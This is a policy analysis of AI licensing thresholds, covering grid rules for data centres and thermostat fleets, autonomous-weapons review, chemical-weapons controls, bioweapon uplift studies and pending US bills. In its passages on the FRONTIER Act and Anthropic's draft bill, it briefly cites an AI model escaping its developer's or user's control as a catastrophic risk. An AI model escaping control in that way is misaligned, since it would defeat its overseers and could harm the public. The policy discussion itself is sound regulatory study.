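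Equipment can react at the same time without an attacker, a common owner or a central command. The data centres did so because they were exposed to the same voltage drops and enough of them had similar settings. They were large commercial buildings, however, so this doesn't prove that home appliances would behave the same way.

### How NERC and FERC responded

In its review of the 2024 event, NERC asked whether large electricity users should have to register with it, as power plants do. It published a similar review of cryptocurrency mines in January 2026. That spring it prepared a Level 3 alert on matters such as modelling, monitoring and protection, as a stopgap while it wrote binding rules.

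NERC first proposed a threshold of 20 megawatts in April 2026, for sites connected at 60 kilovolts and containing more than 1 megawatt of computing equipment (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*). By August it had raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and the connection voltage to 100 kilovolts (Meier 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update*).

The change could matter a great deal, because the 60 data centres in the 2024 event lost an average of 25 megawatts each, which is above the April figure but below the August one. Some were surely much larger, and NERC may count several buildings as one site, so the new threshold would probably still cover part of that demand. Even so, a rule that applies to each site separately can miss a group of smaller sites that disconnect together.

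FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued six days before the July 2026 event, ordered NERC to submit its first standards and registration rules by the end of the year. The drafts require owners to provide data on how their sites respond to disturbances, install recording equipment and follow grid operators' instructions. They don't yet specify the voltage drops that a site must withstand without disconnecting. Those requirements address the cause of all three events most directly, but PJM doesn't expect them until 2027.

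The drafts passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, estimates that FERC will approve the standards in early 2027. Two and a half years after the first event, NERC still has no binding standard for these sites.

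### Licensing the device, the company or the megawatts

To prevent similar trouble from home devices, legislators could require a licence for each type of device. That would break the promise to consumers most plainly, since thermostats, water heaters, chargers and batteries would all need permission. It would also miss much of the danger, because a regulator could test a thermostat thoroughly and still learn little about the company server that sends its commands. Basic security rules for devices, such as requiring secure updates and banning shared passwords, would help without requiring prior approval.

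Licensing the companies that can command the devices makes more sense than licensing each product. There are far fewer companies, and a regulator could examine the AI that chooses the commands and the people who can override it. But several companies may be able to control the same air conditioner, including its manufacturer, the maker of the thermostat and the provider of a voice assistant. The rule would also need to set a minimum number of devices, or it could cover a start-up with 500 customers.

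A licensing threshold can be set in megawatts of equipment under common control. Grid rules already use combined totals like this for some systems. Congress would probably need to pass a new law to apply the threshold to equipment in homes, because federal reliability law excludes local distribution. Companies above the threshold would need a licence, but their customers would not need permission.

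### A fleet of 600,000 thermostats

Suppose a company controls 600,000 thermostats in Texas, which has its own separate grid. Soltan and colleagues assumed in one estimate that each thermostat controls two 1-kilowatt air conditioners. On that assumption, the fleet controls 1,200 megawatts. Four existing figures would give different results:

| Possible threshold | Where the figure comes from | Thermostats needed | Company covered? |
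|---|---|---|---|
| 50 megawatts | NERC's draft rule for data centres | 25,000 | Yes |
| 300 megawatts | Grid rule for automatic systems that cut off customers | 150,000 | Yes |
| 1,500 megawatts | Grid rule for power plants | 750,000 | No |
| 2,700 megawatts | Texas reserves cited by Huang and colleagues | 1,350,000 | No |

How much demand the company could remove or add would depend on the weather. On a hot afternoon with 70 percent of the air conditioners running, it could remove 840 megawatts by turning them off, or add 360 megawatts by turning on the rest. On a mild night with 5 percent running, it could remove only 60 megawatts but add 1,140. A rule based on the fleet's full capacity would avoid arguments about which day to measure.

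The company may not know the size of each customer's air conditioner, so the regulator would have to set a standard figure per thermostat. That figure could affect whether the company needs a licence. *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) assumes 2 kilowatts for a single air conditioner. With two of those per thermostat, the same fleet would control 2,400 megawatts, which is above the 1,500-megawatt licensing threshold.

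A threshold of 50 megawatts seems too low for a licence, since it is less than a tenth of a percent of the Texas peak. A threshold of 1,500 megawatts is about 2 percent of that peak and well within the reserves, but a smaller fleet concentrated in one city might still overload local lines. A sensible compromise would require a short filing at 300 megawatts and a licence at 1,500, or a licence at a lower level if the grid operator's studies showed a local danger. The Texas company would have to file, but would need a licence only if those studies found too many of its thermostats in one area.

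The count should include every device the company can command. The company may normally adjust only a tenth of its thermostats at a time, or 120 megawatts, but a software error or an intruder could adjust more. If the company divided the fleet between two systems with separate staff, logins and software, each would control 600 megawatts, and the regulator could reasonably count them separately. Two brands that rent the same AI service to send their commands should count as one fleet, because one mistake could affect both.

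A simple technical rule might make many licences unnecessary. If each thermostat waited for a random period of up to 30 minutes before carrying out a remote command, the 1,200-megawatt change would average 40 megawatts a minute, which would give power plants time to adjust. The delay would have to be built into the thermostat so that someone who took over the company's server couldn't switch it off.

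Such a rule should apply to small fleets too. Ten companies with 100,000 thermostats each would all be below the 300-megawatt threshold, so none would need to file a form, but together they would control 2,000 megawatts. If their software reacted to the same drop in price within the same few seconds, demand on the grid would jump by more than the amount lost in Virginia in 2024.

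## What counts as a weapons-relevant use

A licensing rule for weapons-relevant AI has far fewer measurable quantities to rely on than a rule for industrial plants, where an inspector can check megawatts or pounds of chlorine. Proposals also tend to treat AI inside a weapon and AI that helps a person make one as a single category. Purpose is harder to establish in the second case, because a chatbot's developer may never learn why someone asked about laboratory methods, whereas a military that buys a self-targeting drone states its purpose.

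### Approval for autonomous weapons

The US military has required approval for some autonomous weapons since 2012. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, but a presidential order set a deadline of early September 2026 for a new version.

Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flotilla, but not a whole type of ship.

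Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops use it. If the officials do nothing, the weapon can't go ahead. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. At the first review, the officials check that the design leaves commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. They also check for testing plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they look for results, including tests under realistic conditions, trained operators and a way to monitor the weapon in service.

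Some invented weapons show where the line falls.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only the vehicles its operator picks | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that attacks any tank of a certain model in an area | Yes | The operator has chosen a type of target, not particular tanks |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles fired at a crewed ship | No | Defends people against an attack that leaves little time to react |
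| Jammer that disables enemy radios by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| Approved drone with new software for very different targets | Yes | The earlier approval no longer covers it |

The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed vehicles. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. That may be a good reason for the Pentagon to exclude them, but legislators who borrowed its definition for an AI licence would leave out cyber weapons, which are among the weapons they worry about most. The same official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the reviews also exclude laboratory research and early prototypes.

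One rule worth copying is that a programme claiming an exemption must record its reasons before development and again before fielding. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company that decides its product isn't a safety component may leave no record for a regulator to find.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the rule may have discouraged projects that the reviewers would have approved. Lawfare describes confusion inside the department about the scope of the review, and says some leaders saw the review as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all.

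The boundary is now under revision. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. CSIS wants the definition to cover the "kill chain", the linked software that takes a military from finding a target to attacking it. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to an overhaul. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would also make the human-judgment requirement law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

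CSIS has identified a real problem. Suppose a program ranks 200 possible targets an hour and an officer approves each one. The officer has 18 seconds per target, but the system still counts as semi-autonomous because a person makes the selection. As with the dispatch adviser at the power plant, records of the officers' responses would help show whether they are really choosing the targets.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

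Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a separate legal review of new weapons. A member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This covers weapons bought from abroad as well as those made at home, with or without AI.

The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review even for the semi-autonomous weapons that don't need senior approval, so legal review, the lighter of the two checks, covers more weapons.

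Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and no international body checks the result. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse. That works fairly well for a rifle but less well for a weapon whose behaviour depends on software, because an update can change what the weapon attacks without changing anything a reviewer could see from the outside.

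### Why a military buyer makes the boundary easier

The Pentagon both buys and regulates its weapons. It writes the specification, so it knows what a weapon is for, and it can refuse to pay for one that hasn't passed review. It can also test the weapon without asking the seller to reveal secrets to an outside agency. A vendor might describe a targeting system as an office tool to avoid a civilian licence, but it would gain little by telling the Pentagon the same thing, because the military would then have no reason to buy the system as a weapon.

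Farmers could still get the same vision software for counting sheep without anyone applying for permission, because only the weapon needs approval. But the approval isn't independent, since the people who grant it work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and outsiders rarely learn what they decided. A national licensing law could probably leave AI inside weapons to defence departments, with Congress checking how often they use the waiver, and concentrate on AI that helps people outside government with weapons.

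### One chemical under three kinds of control

A chatbot that could help someone make a weapon resembles a dual-use chemical, which has both ordinary and harmful uses. Triethanolamine, for example, is an ingredient of shampoo, detergent and cement additives, but it can also be used to make a chemical weapon. Governments control it in three ways.

One way to define weapons-relevant uses is to list materials and set quantity thresholds for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and close precursors with few other uses, and a facility that makes more than 100 grams of them a year needs its government's approval. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and companies must declare them at much smaller amounts than Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk. For example, a site that produces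 more than 30 tonnes a year of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, must declare it, and one that produces more than 200 tonnes can expect international inspectors. These thresholds apply to production, so a shampoo factory that buys 500 tonnes but makes none does not have to declare it.

The Convention also has a purpose test, the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Ten kilograms of triethanolamine is lawful in a cosmetics workshop but is legally a chemical weapon if its owner means to make one with it, even though the amount is thousands of times below the reporting threshold. The test also covers chemicals that aren't on any schedule, such as chlorine, which international investigators concluded Syrian government forces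 had used as a weapon.

On paper, the purpose test covers everything dangerous, but an inspector can't tell what a drum's contents are for by looking at them. Quantity helps, because a small workshop would have trouble justifying 20 tonnes. Otherwise the authorities need evidence of what the owner plans to do, and they usually start looking for it only after something has made them suspicious.

Export controls combine a list of items with tests of what an item was designed for and what the exporter knows. The Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate their controls, lists triethanolamine as a precursor, and an American company generally needs a licence to ship it to a country outside the group. The EU's version of the list exempts mixtures that contain no more than 30 percent of the chemical, along with consumer goods in retail packaging, so shampoo can cross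 borders freely. Narrow AI licensing would offer consumers something close to this exemption, which has worked because nobody can easily extract the chemical from shampoo in bulk.

Many equipment and software entries on the American lists cover only items "specially designed" for a controlled use. The definition first includes products whose development gave them the properties that matter for that use, and parts or software made for a controlled product. It then excludes ordinary items such as screws, and parts or software that a company developed for general use with no particular product in mind. This test is unnecessary for triethanolamine, because its molecules are the same whoever makes them. A chatbot would probably not count as specially designed for weapons, however useful it could be for weapons work, because its developer built it for general use.

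Finally, a catch-all control covers unlisted items. An American exporter needs a licence for any product that it knows the buyer will use to make chemical or biological weapons. Deliberately ignoring obvious signs counts as knowing. For example, the list may exempt a weak triethanolamine mixture, but the exporter would still need a licence if it knew that the buyer ran a weapons programme.

Before an AI model is released, a regulator could normally control it only through a list, either by naming the model or by setting a threshold that the developer can check. A general-purpose model has no users yet whose intentions the regulator could examine. Export law can still apply to AI, and in June 2026 two models came to need an export licence.

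Tests of purpose and knowledge are more useful once people start using a model. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic could do that because its customers' requests pass through its servers, but a developer would not see the requests people make to a model they download and run themselves.

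### Measuring help with weapons before release

A list of dangerous models needs a good test for deciding which models to include. Researchers measure "uplift", the extra help a person gets from AI, by comparing people who have the AI with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic code, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only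 the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on this, their main measure. The group with AI had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but chance could plausibly explain that gap too. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

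The result is reassuring about those models but doesn't rule out a worrying effect. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, and with so few successes they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, they would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. But a determined group could have more than eight weeks, and would probably be more practised with AI than volunteers who had four hours of training.

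*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for work done on computers. The researchers gave 57 novices biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also tried. The models working alone often did better than the participants who used them.

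The two studies used overlapping generations of models, so the difference probably comes more from the tasks. Answering a hard question about a laboratory method is easier than carrying the method out with unfamiliar equipment. A regulator that relied on written tests might require approval for many models that give a novice little practical help, but one that waited for laboratory trials might act too late. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September 2026, while the trial took eight weeks of laboratory work and another six months to publish.

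### The thresholds that developers apply

Developers already have to make this decision for their own purposes. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use an existing type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher level, CB-2, covers new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's framework has a level much like CB-1, called High, and the company has treated products as reaching it since 2025.

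Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic gave its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, the same classification in July. Yet Opus 5.5 is a general product. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) promotes it for coding and office work, and one customer used it to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day. If Congress required a licence for every CB-1 model, the requirement would cover software that people use to write spreadsheets. A 2024 Senate bill on weapons risks from advanced AI faced a similar problem.

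The classification is partly a precaution. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and explains that it has treated earlier models conservatively. It had already given Claude Opus 4 stricter protections in 2025, and that model was among those available in the laboratory trial that found no significant difference. Although a company can apply safeguards on a suspicion, a regulator that refuses a licence may have to defend its reasons in court. A legal threshold would therefore need either clearer evidence or a statute that requires the regulator to presume danger.

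Expert judgement doesn't remove the uncertainty. Anthropic asked specialists to score Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (rare insights). Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it a 0. In a separate exercise, biologists worked with AI experts to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

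Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2 because it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made errors that only an expert would catch. These weaknesses are serious but hard to quantify in a way that another laboratory could reproduce. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, found that most of the decision depended on human-run tests for such weaknesses.

A product's behaviour also depends on the safeguards around the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable blocks some biology requests and is open to anyone, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly. A regulator could require a licence only for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, as long as Fable's blocks held.

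A model's blocks can change after release. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made the model block about 85 percent fewer biology requests because it had been stopping too many harmless ones. Anthropic continued to bar risky work in fields such as virology and toxicology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 questions, sorted into topics that everyone should be able to ask about, topics for verified researchers and topics to restrict. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37 to 57 percent in early November. The change helped biologists, but a regulator who had approved the model in October would have approved a product that behaved differently from the one in use after the change.

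### Chatbots and biological design tools

Some of the AI most relevant to weapons consists of biological design tools rather than chatbots. These tools learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences, and scientists use them to predict what a molecule will do or to propose a new one. They are often much smaller than chatbots, and universities publish many of them for anyone to download. The drug-discovery model that generated toxic molecules was a similar tool for chemistry.

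A chatbot can explain each step to a beginner, so it mainly increases the number of people who might try to make a known weapon. A design tool is of little use to someone who can't interpret its output or work in a laboratory, but it might help an expert find something new. The two risks roughly match CB-1 and CB-2, and a rule that detects one can easily miss the other.

The United States briefly had a separate, lower reporting threshold for biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. The order did not require approval, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The lower threshold would have covered ESM3, a 2024 protein model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train, but not a small tool that a university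 group could train on a few processors.

| Where the line is drawn | General chatbots | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| High computing threshold | Covers the largest, whatever their use | Misses nearly all |
| Lower threshold for biological training data | Misses them, since most of their data is other text | Covers large tools, including harmless ones |
| Ability to help a beginner make a known weapon | Covers products such as Opus 5.5 | Probably misses most |
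| Ability to replace a rare expert | Misses Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, on Anthropic's judgement | Might cover the most advanced |
| Purpose for which the developer supplies it | Misses products sold for office work | Misses tools supplied for medicine |
| Supplier's knowledge of the user's plans | Works if the supplier can see the requests | Fails once people have downloaded the tool |

A workable list would therefore need at least two entries, one for general models that testing shows can give practical help with weapons and another for biological tools with particular dangerous functions. The second should depend on what a tool can design and the data it was trained on, because size is a poor guide. A developer who trains a tool on plant enzymes should be able to show quickly that it is exempt.

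Even two entries, one for general models and one for specialised tools, could miss the risk of using them together. A chatbot that writes code can install a design tool, run it and explain the results to someone who couldn't have used it alone. Hong and colleagues warn that their trial doesn't measure what models can do with such tools. A regulator that tested the chatbot and the design tool separately could reasonably pass both, so it should test each general model with the specialised tools its users can already download.

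## General-purpose models that fit every category

The same general-purpose model can draft a travel agent's emails, recommend chlorine doses at a waterworks and answer a stranger's questions about growing a virus. If a law requires a licence only for certain purposes, the developer can truthfully say that the model has no particular purpose. The law then doesn't cover the stranger's use of the model, and perhaps not the waterworks' use either. But if legislators cover every model capable of the dangerous jobs, the law also applies to models used for harmless work such as drafting the travel agent's emails.

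Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a version of this objection in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of very large models. He said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would have applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. Less than three months later, five US senators drafted a bill meant to address only weapons, but it also covered ordinary chatbots.

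### A weapons bill that covered ordinary chatbots

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), also known as S. 5616, dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Mitt Romney introduced it with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent. A model had to meet three conditions to be covered:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations
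- it was either "broadly capable" and general-purpose, or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities
- people in the United States could use it

The second condition extended coverage to chatbots. A large model sold only as a homework tutor would have been covered if it could do many other tasks. A weather model of the same size would have been exempt because it is neither general-purpose nor designed for a listed field. A biology model like ESM3 would also have been exempt because it took about a hundredth of the computation needed to qualify.

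The senators' bill included general models, citing 2023 testimony that broadly capable models could help create extreme national security risks and that the government might lack the power to respond. A bill limited to models designed for the listed fields would have missed general models, as the "specially designed" test in export law probably would.

Under section 5, a new office in the Commerce Department would have had a year to design a standard test. Before releasing a covered model, the developer would run the test itself and send the office the results with a written notice. The under secretary in charge could then decide whether to start a review. Any review would have to finish within 90 days of the office accepting the notice, and it would consider the developer's safeguards as well as the model's abilities.

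If the under secretary found the remaining risk to national security too high, they could prohibit the release but had to explain why. The developer could then ask for a second review, which the office had to finish within another 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also had 90 days. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison. Other breaches carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

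The bill did not quite require pre-deployment approval. It banned the release of a model that the office had prohibited, but it didn't expressly ban a release during a review, or when the office never started one. The Commerce Department could have set a waiting period by regulation. Without one, a developer could have released a model if the office had not acted, just as a company could sell a new drug under the American drug law of 1938 if the regulator had not acted within 60 days.

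The test measured danger against a baseline, which the bill defined as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to a covered model. Read literally, the baseline includes help from smaller AI models that the bill didn't cover. Suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of completing a dangerous task with the internet alone, 6 percent with a small free model and 7 percent with a new covered one. The new model adds five percentage points compared with no AI, but only one compared with the small free model. A regulator could defend either comparison, and the choice might decide whether the model passed.

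### Narrow questions about broad products

S. 5616 limited which risks the regulator could examine more than which products it covered. The office could not require tests for any risk outside the five categories, so it could not have used the evaluation to hold up a chatbot over bias or bad medical advice. That limit protects against a regulator who wants to examine everything, and courts could enforce it.

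The bill would also have spared most businesses that use a large model. A travel agency that sent its requests to the developer's servers would have had nothing to file, because it neither trained nor released the model, so one review could have covered thousands of products. But the bill counted as a developer anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, meaning trains it further on new examples. A start-up that downloaded a large model, fine-tuned it to teach French and sold the result would apparently have had to test it for nuclear risks.

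Delays could also have affected consumers. A model that failed its first review and passed the second might have reached the public six months late, when its developer might already have had a newer one ready.

The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, 15 days after its introduction. Several later proposals have taken the same approach of covering general models but testing them for particular dangers.

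### What the 2026 proposals cover

The proposals differ more in what they require of developers than in the models they cover.

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of cyber ability | None: developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release | Issued in June 2026 |
| Secure AI Act (S. 5061) | High performance on tasks that pose serious risks, including after modification | Give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before release, and register the model | Introduced in July 2026 |
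| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | General-purpose design and more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties reserved for big spenders | Publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year | Introduced in July 2026 and since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Get approval before release | Introduced in December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Meet government standards and allow government testing before internal or external use | Discussion draft |

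Executive Order 14409 covers the narrowest subject because its tests measure only cyber ability. Those tests are secret, which matters less while participation is voluntary.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require a developer to hand over a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the software needed to run it, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The NSA would test the model and offer guidance, but the developer could release the model without following that guidance or waiting for the tests to finish. A developer that withheld access could be fined at least $100,000 a day. The bill covers systems that combine several models as well as single models, so it could apply to a chatbot that operates a biological design tool.

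Warner's bill can have a broad trigger because it requires so little of developers. A company whose harmless model meets the trigger loses some privacy and staff time but can still release the model on schedule. DHS used the same logic when it made chemical sites fill in a short form before deciding which of them needed guards.

The other bills give the government more power. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They describe only MONITOR as a full licensing system, and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which is less voluntary than the executive order suggests, since two models came to need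 export licences in June. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to check the models. It is the only one of the three with bipartisan sponsors. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise it because most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

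None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, as S. 5616 did, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The July FRONTIER Act and the gap for infrastructure

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act, covers only models "designed for generality of output". It would therefore exempt a very large model built solely for biology, which S. 5616 would have covered. The bill defines a catastrophic risk partly by the help a model gives someone developing a biological weapon.

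Under the July text, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving weapons help that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a general-purpose model that controls a waterworks misreads a sensor and poisons 60 people. The harm is large enough, but the model has not helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control. A misread sensor is not a cyberattack, and an honest mistake by a human operator would not normally be murder or assault, so the accident seems to fall outside the definition. S. 5616 had the same gap, since a dosing error is not a chemical weapon. Both bills cover the weapons side of a narrow licence but leave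 most of the infrastructure side to other laws.

The July text also treats a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so everyday benefits can count in favour of a dangerous model. Suppose an assistant that 200 million people use for email and homework is as likely to help someone cause a disaster as a research tool with 2,000 users. The assistant could pass while the research tool failed, because the assistant's everyday benefits help to outweigh the risk. A model's generality can therefore make the test easier to pass, though economists might find that reasonable.

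Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that risked harm on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A regulator with other powers can still act on risks outside a narrow list, unless the new law removes those powers.

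### Licensing the installation

One reply to the general-purpose objection is to license each covered installation instead of the model. The waterworks would need permission to connect the model to its dosing controls, but the travel agent would not need permission to use it. This is the asset trigger again, and it largely answers the objection for infrastructure because an inspector only has to check what the installed copy has permission to change.

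The drawback is that if 300 utilities install the same model, the regulator would examine it 300 times. China avoids this by allowing a lighter registration for products that call a model already on file. An infrastructure regulator could likewise keep one technical record per model and ask each utility only about its own plant. Suppose that examining the model takes 1,000 hours and examining each plant takes 40. A shared record would then reduce the total for all 300 utilities from 312,000 hours to 13,000.

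As under the grid standards, the utility would be responsible for following the rules but would depend on a vendor, in this case for the record and for warnings when the model changed. A regulator could refuse to license any installation whose developer had not agreed to provide both. Some developers would decide that water companies were too small a market, and those companies would have to do without the developers' models.

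General-purpose agents, which can operate a computer as a person does, create a less obvious problem. An engineer might ask an assistant on an office laptop to tidy up settings while logged in to the control network. Nobody installed the assistant at the plant, but it can now change whatever the engineer can. To cover this case, a licensing rule would have to count access through an employee's account as a connection, and utilities would need to block unlicensed assistants on any computer used to log in to the control network.

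This approach does nothing about a stranger who asks a general-purpose model about viruses, because that person has no installation to inspect and would not apply for a licence.

### Restricted versions and verified users

A developer can separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones by selling two versions of a model. Anthropic does this with Fable, which is open to anyone, and Mythos, which has fewer blocks. Legislators could require a licence only for the version with fewer blocks.

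The regulator would then be relying on the public version's blocks without having approved them. A licence for Mythos would not have covered the change that loosened Fable's biology blocks in August 2026. A better rule would require the developer to register the public version's blocks and get permission before loosening them in the listed fields. Tightening them should need no permission, so that the developer can fix a weakness as soon as it finds one.

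S. 5616 would not have allowed this division. Its definition applied to the model, so the blocked version would also have needed a notice and a test, although its safeguards would have helped it pass. The division is also useless for infrastructure, because a version that refuses every question about viruses can still set the wrong chlorine dose at a water plant.

Verifying users works better if it applies only to people who want the restricted material. If an assistant has 10 million users and one in 2,000 needs help with advanced virology, the developer has to check 5,000 people. If everyone has to show identification, 10 million people need permission to use a consumer product, which is what a narrow licence was supposed to avoid.

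S. 5616 would have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check the identity of foreign customers and record their names, internet addresses, locations of use and ultimate owners. Those checks might reveal a foreign group training its own model, but not someone misusing a finished chatbot.

Identity checks also assume that credentials are a good sign of harmless intentions. The people Anthropic blocked in September 2026 over possible biological weapons work were scientists, so some of them might have passed such checks. The checks reduce the number of people who can ask and make them easier to trace, but the developer still has to watch what they do.

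### The significant new use rule

American chemical law offers a more promising approach to products that are harmless in most uses. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leave a known substance on the market while requiring advance notice of particular uses.

EPA first proposes a rule naming the substance and the "significant new use", and the public can comment. EPA must consider how much of the substance companies are likely to make, how the use would change people's exposure, and how companies would handle and dispose of the substance. Once the rule is final, anyone who wants to make, import or process the substance for that use must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand. EPA then decides whether the use is likely to present an unreasonable risk. It can allow the use, demand more information, impose conditions or prohibit the use.

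Before 2016, a company could go ahead if EPA did nothing within the notice period. Congress changed the law that year, and a company must now wait for EPA's decision. This makes the rule an approval requirement, limited to the uses EPA has named.

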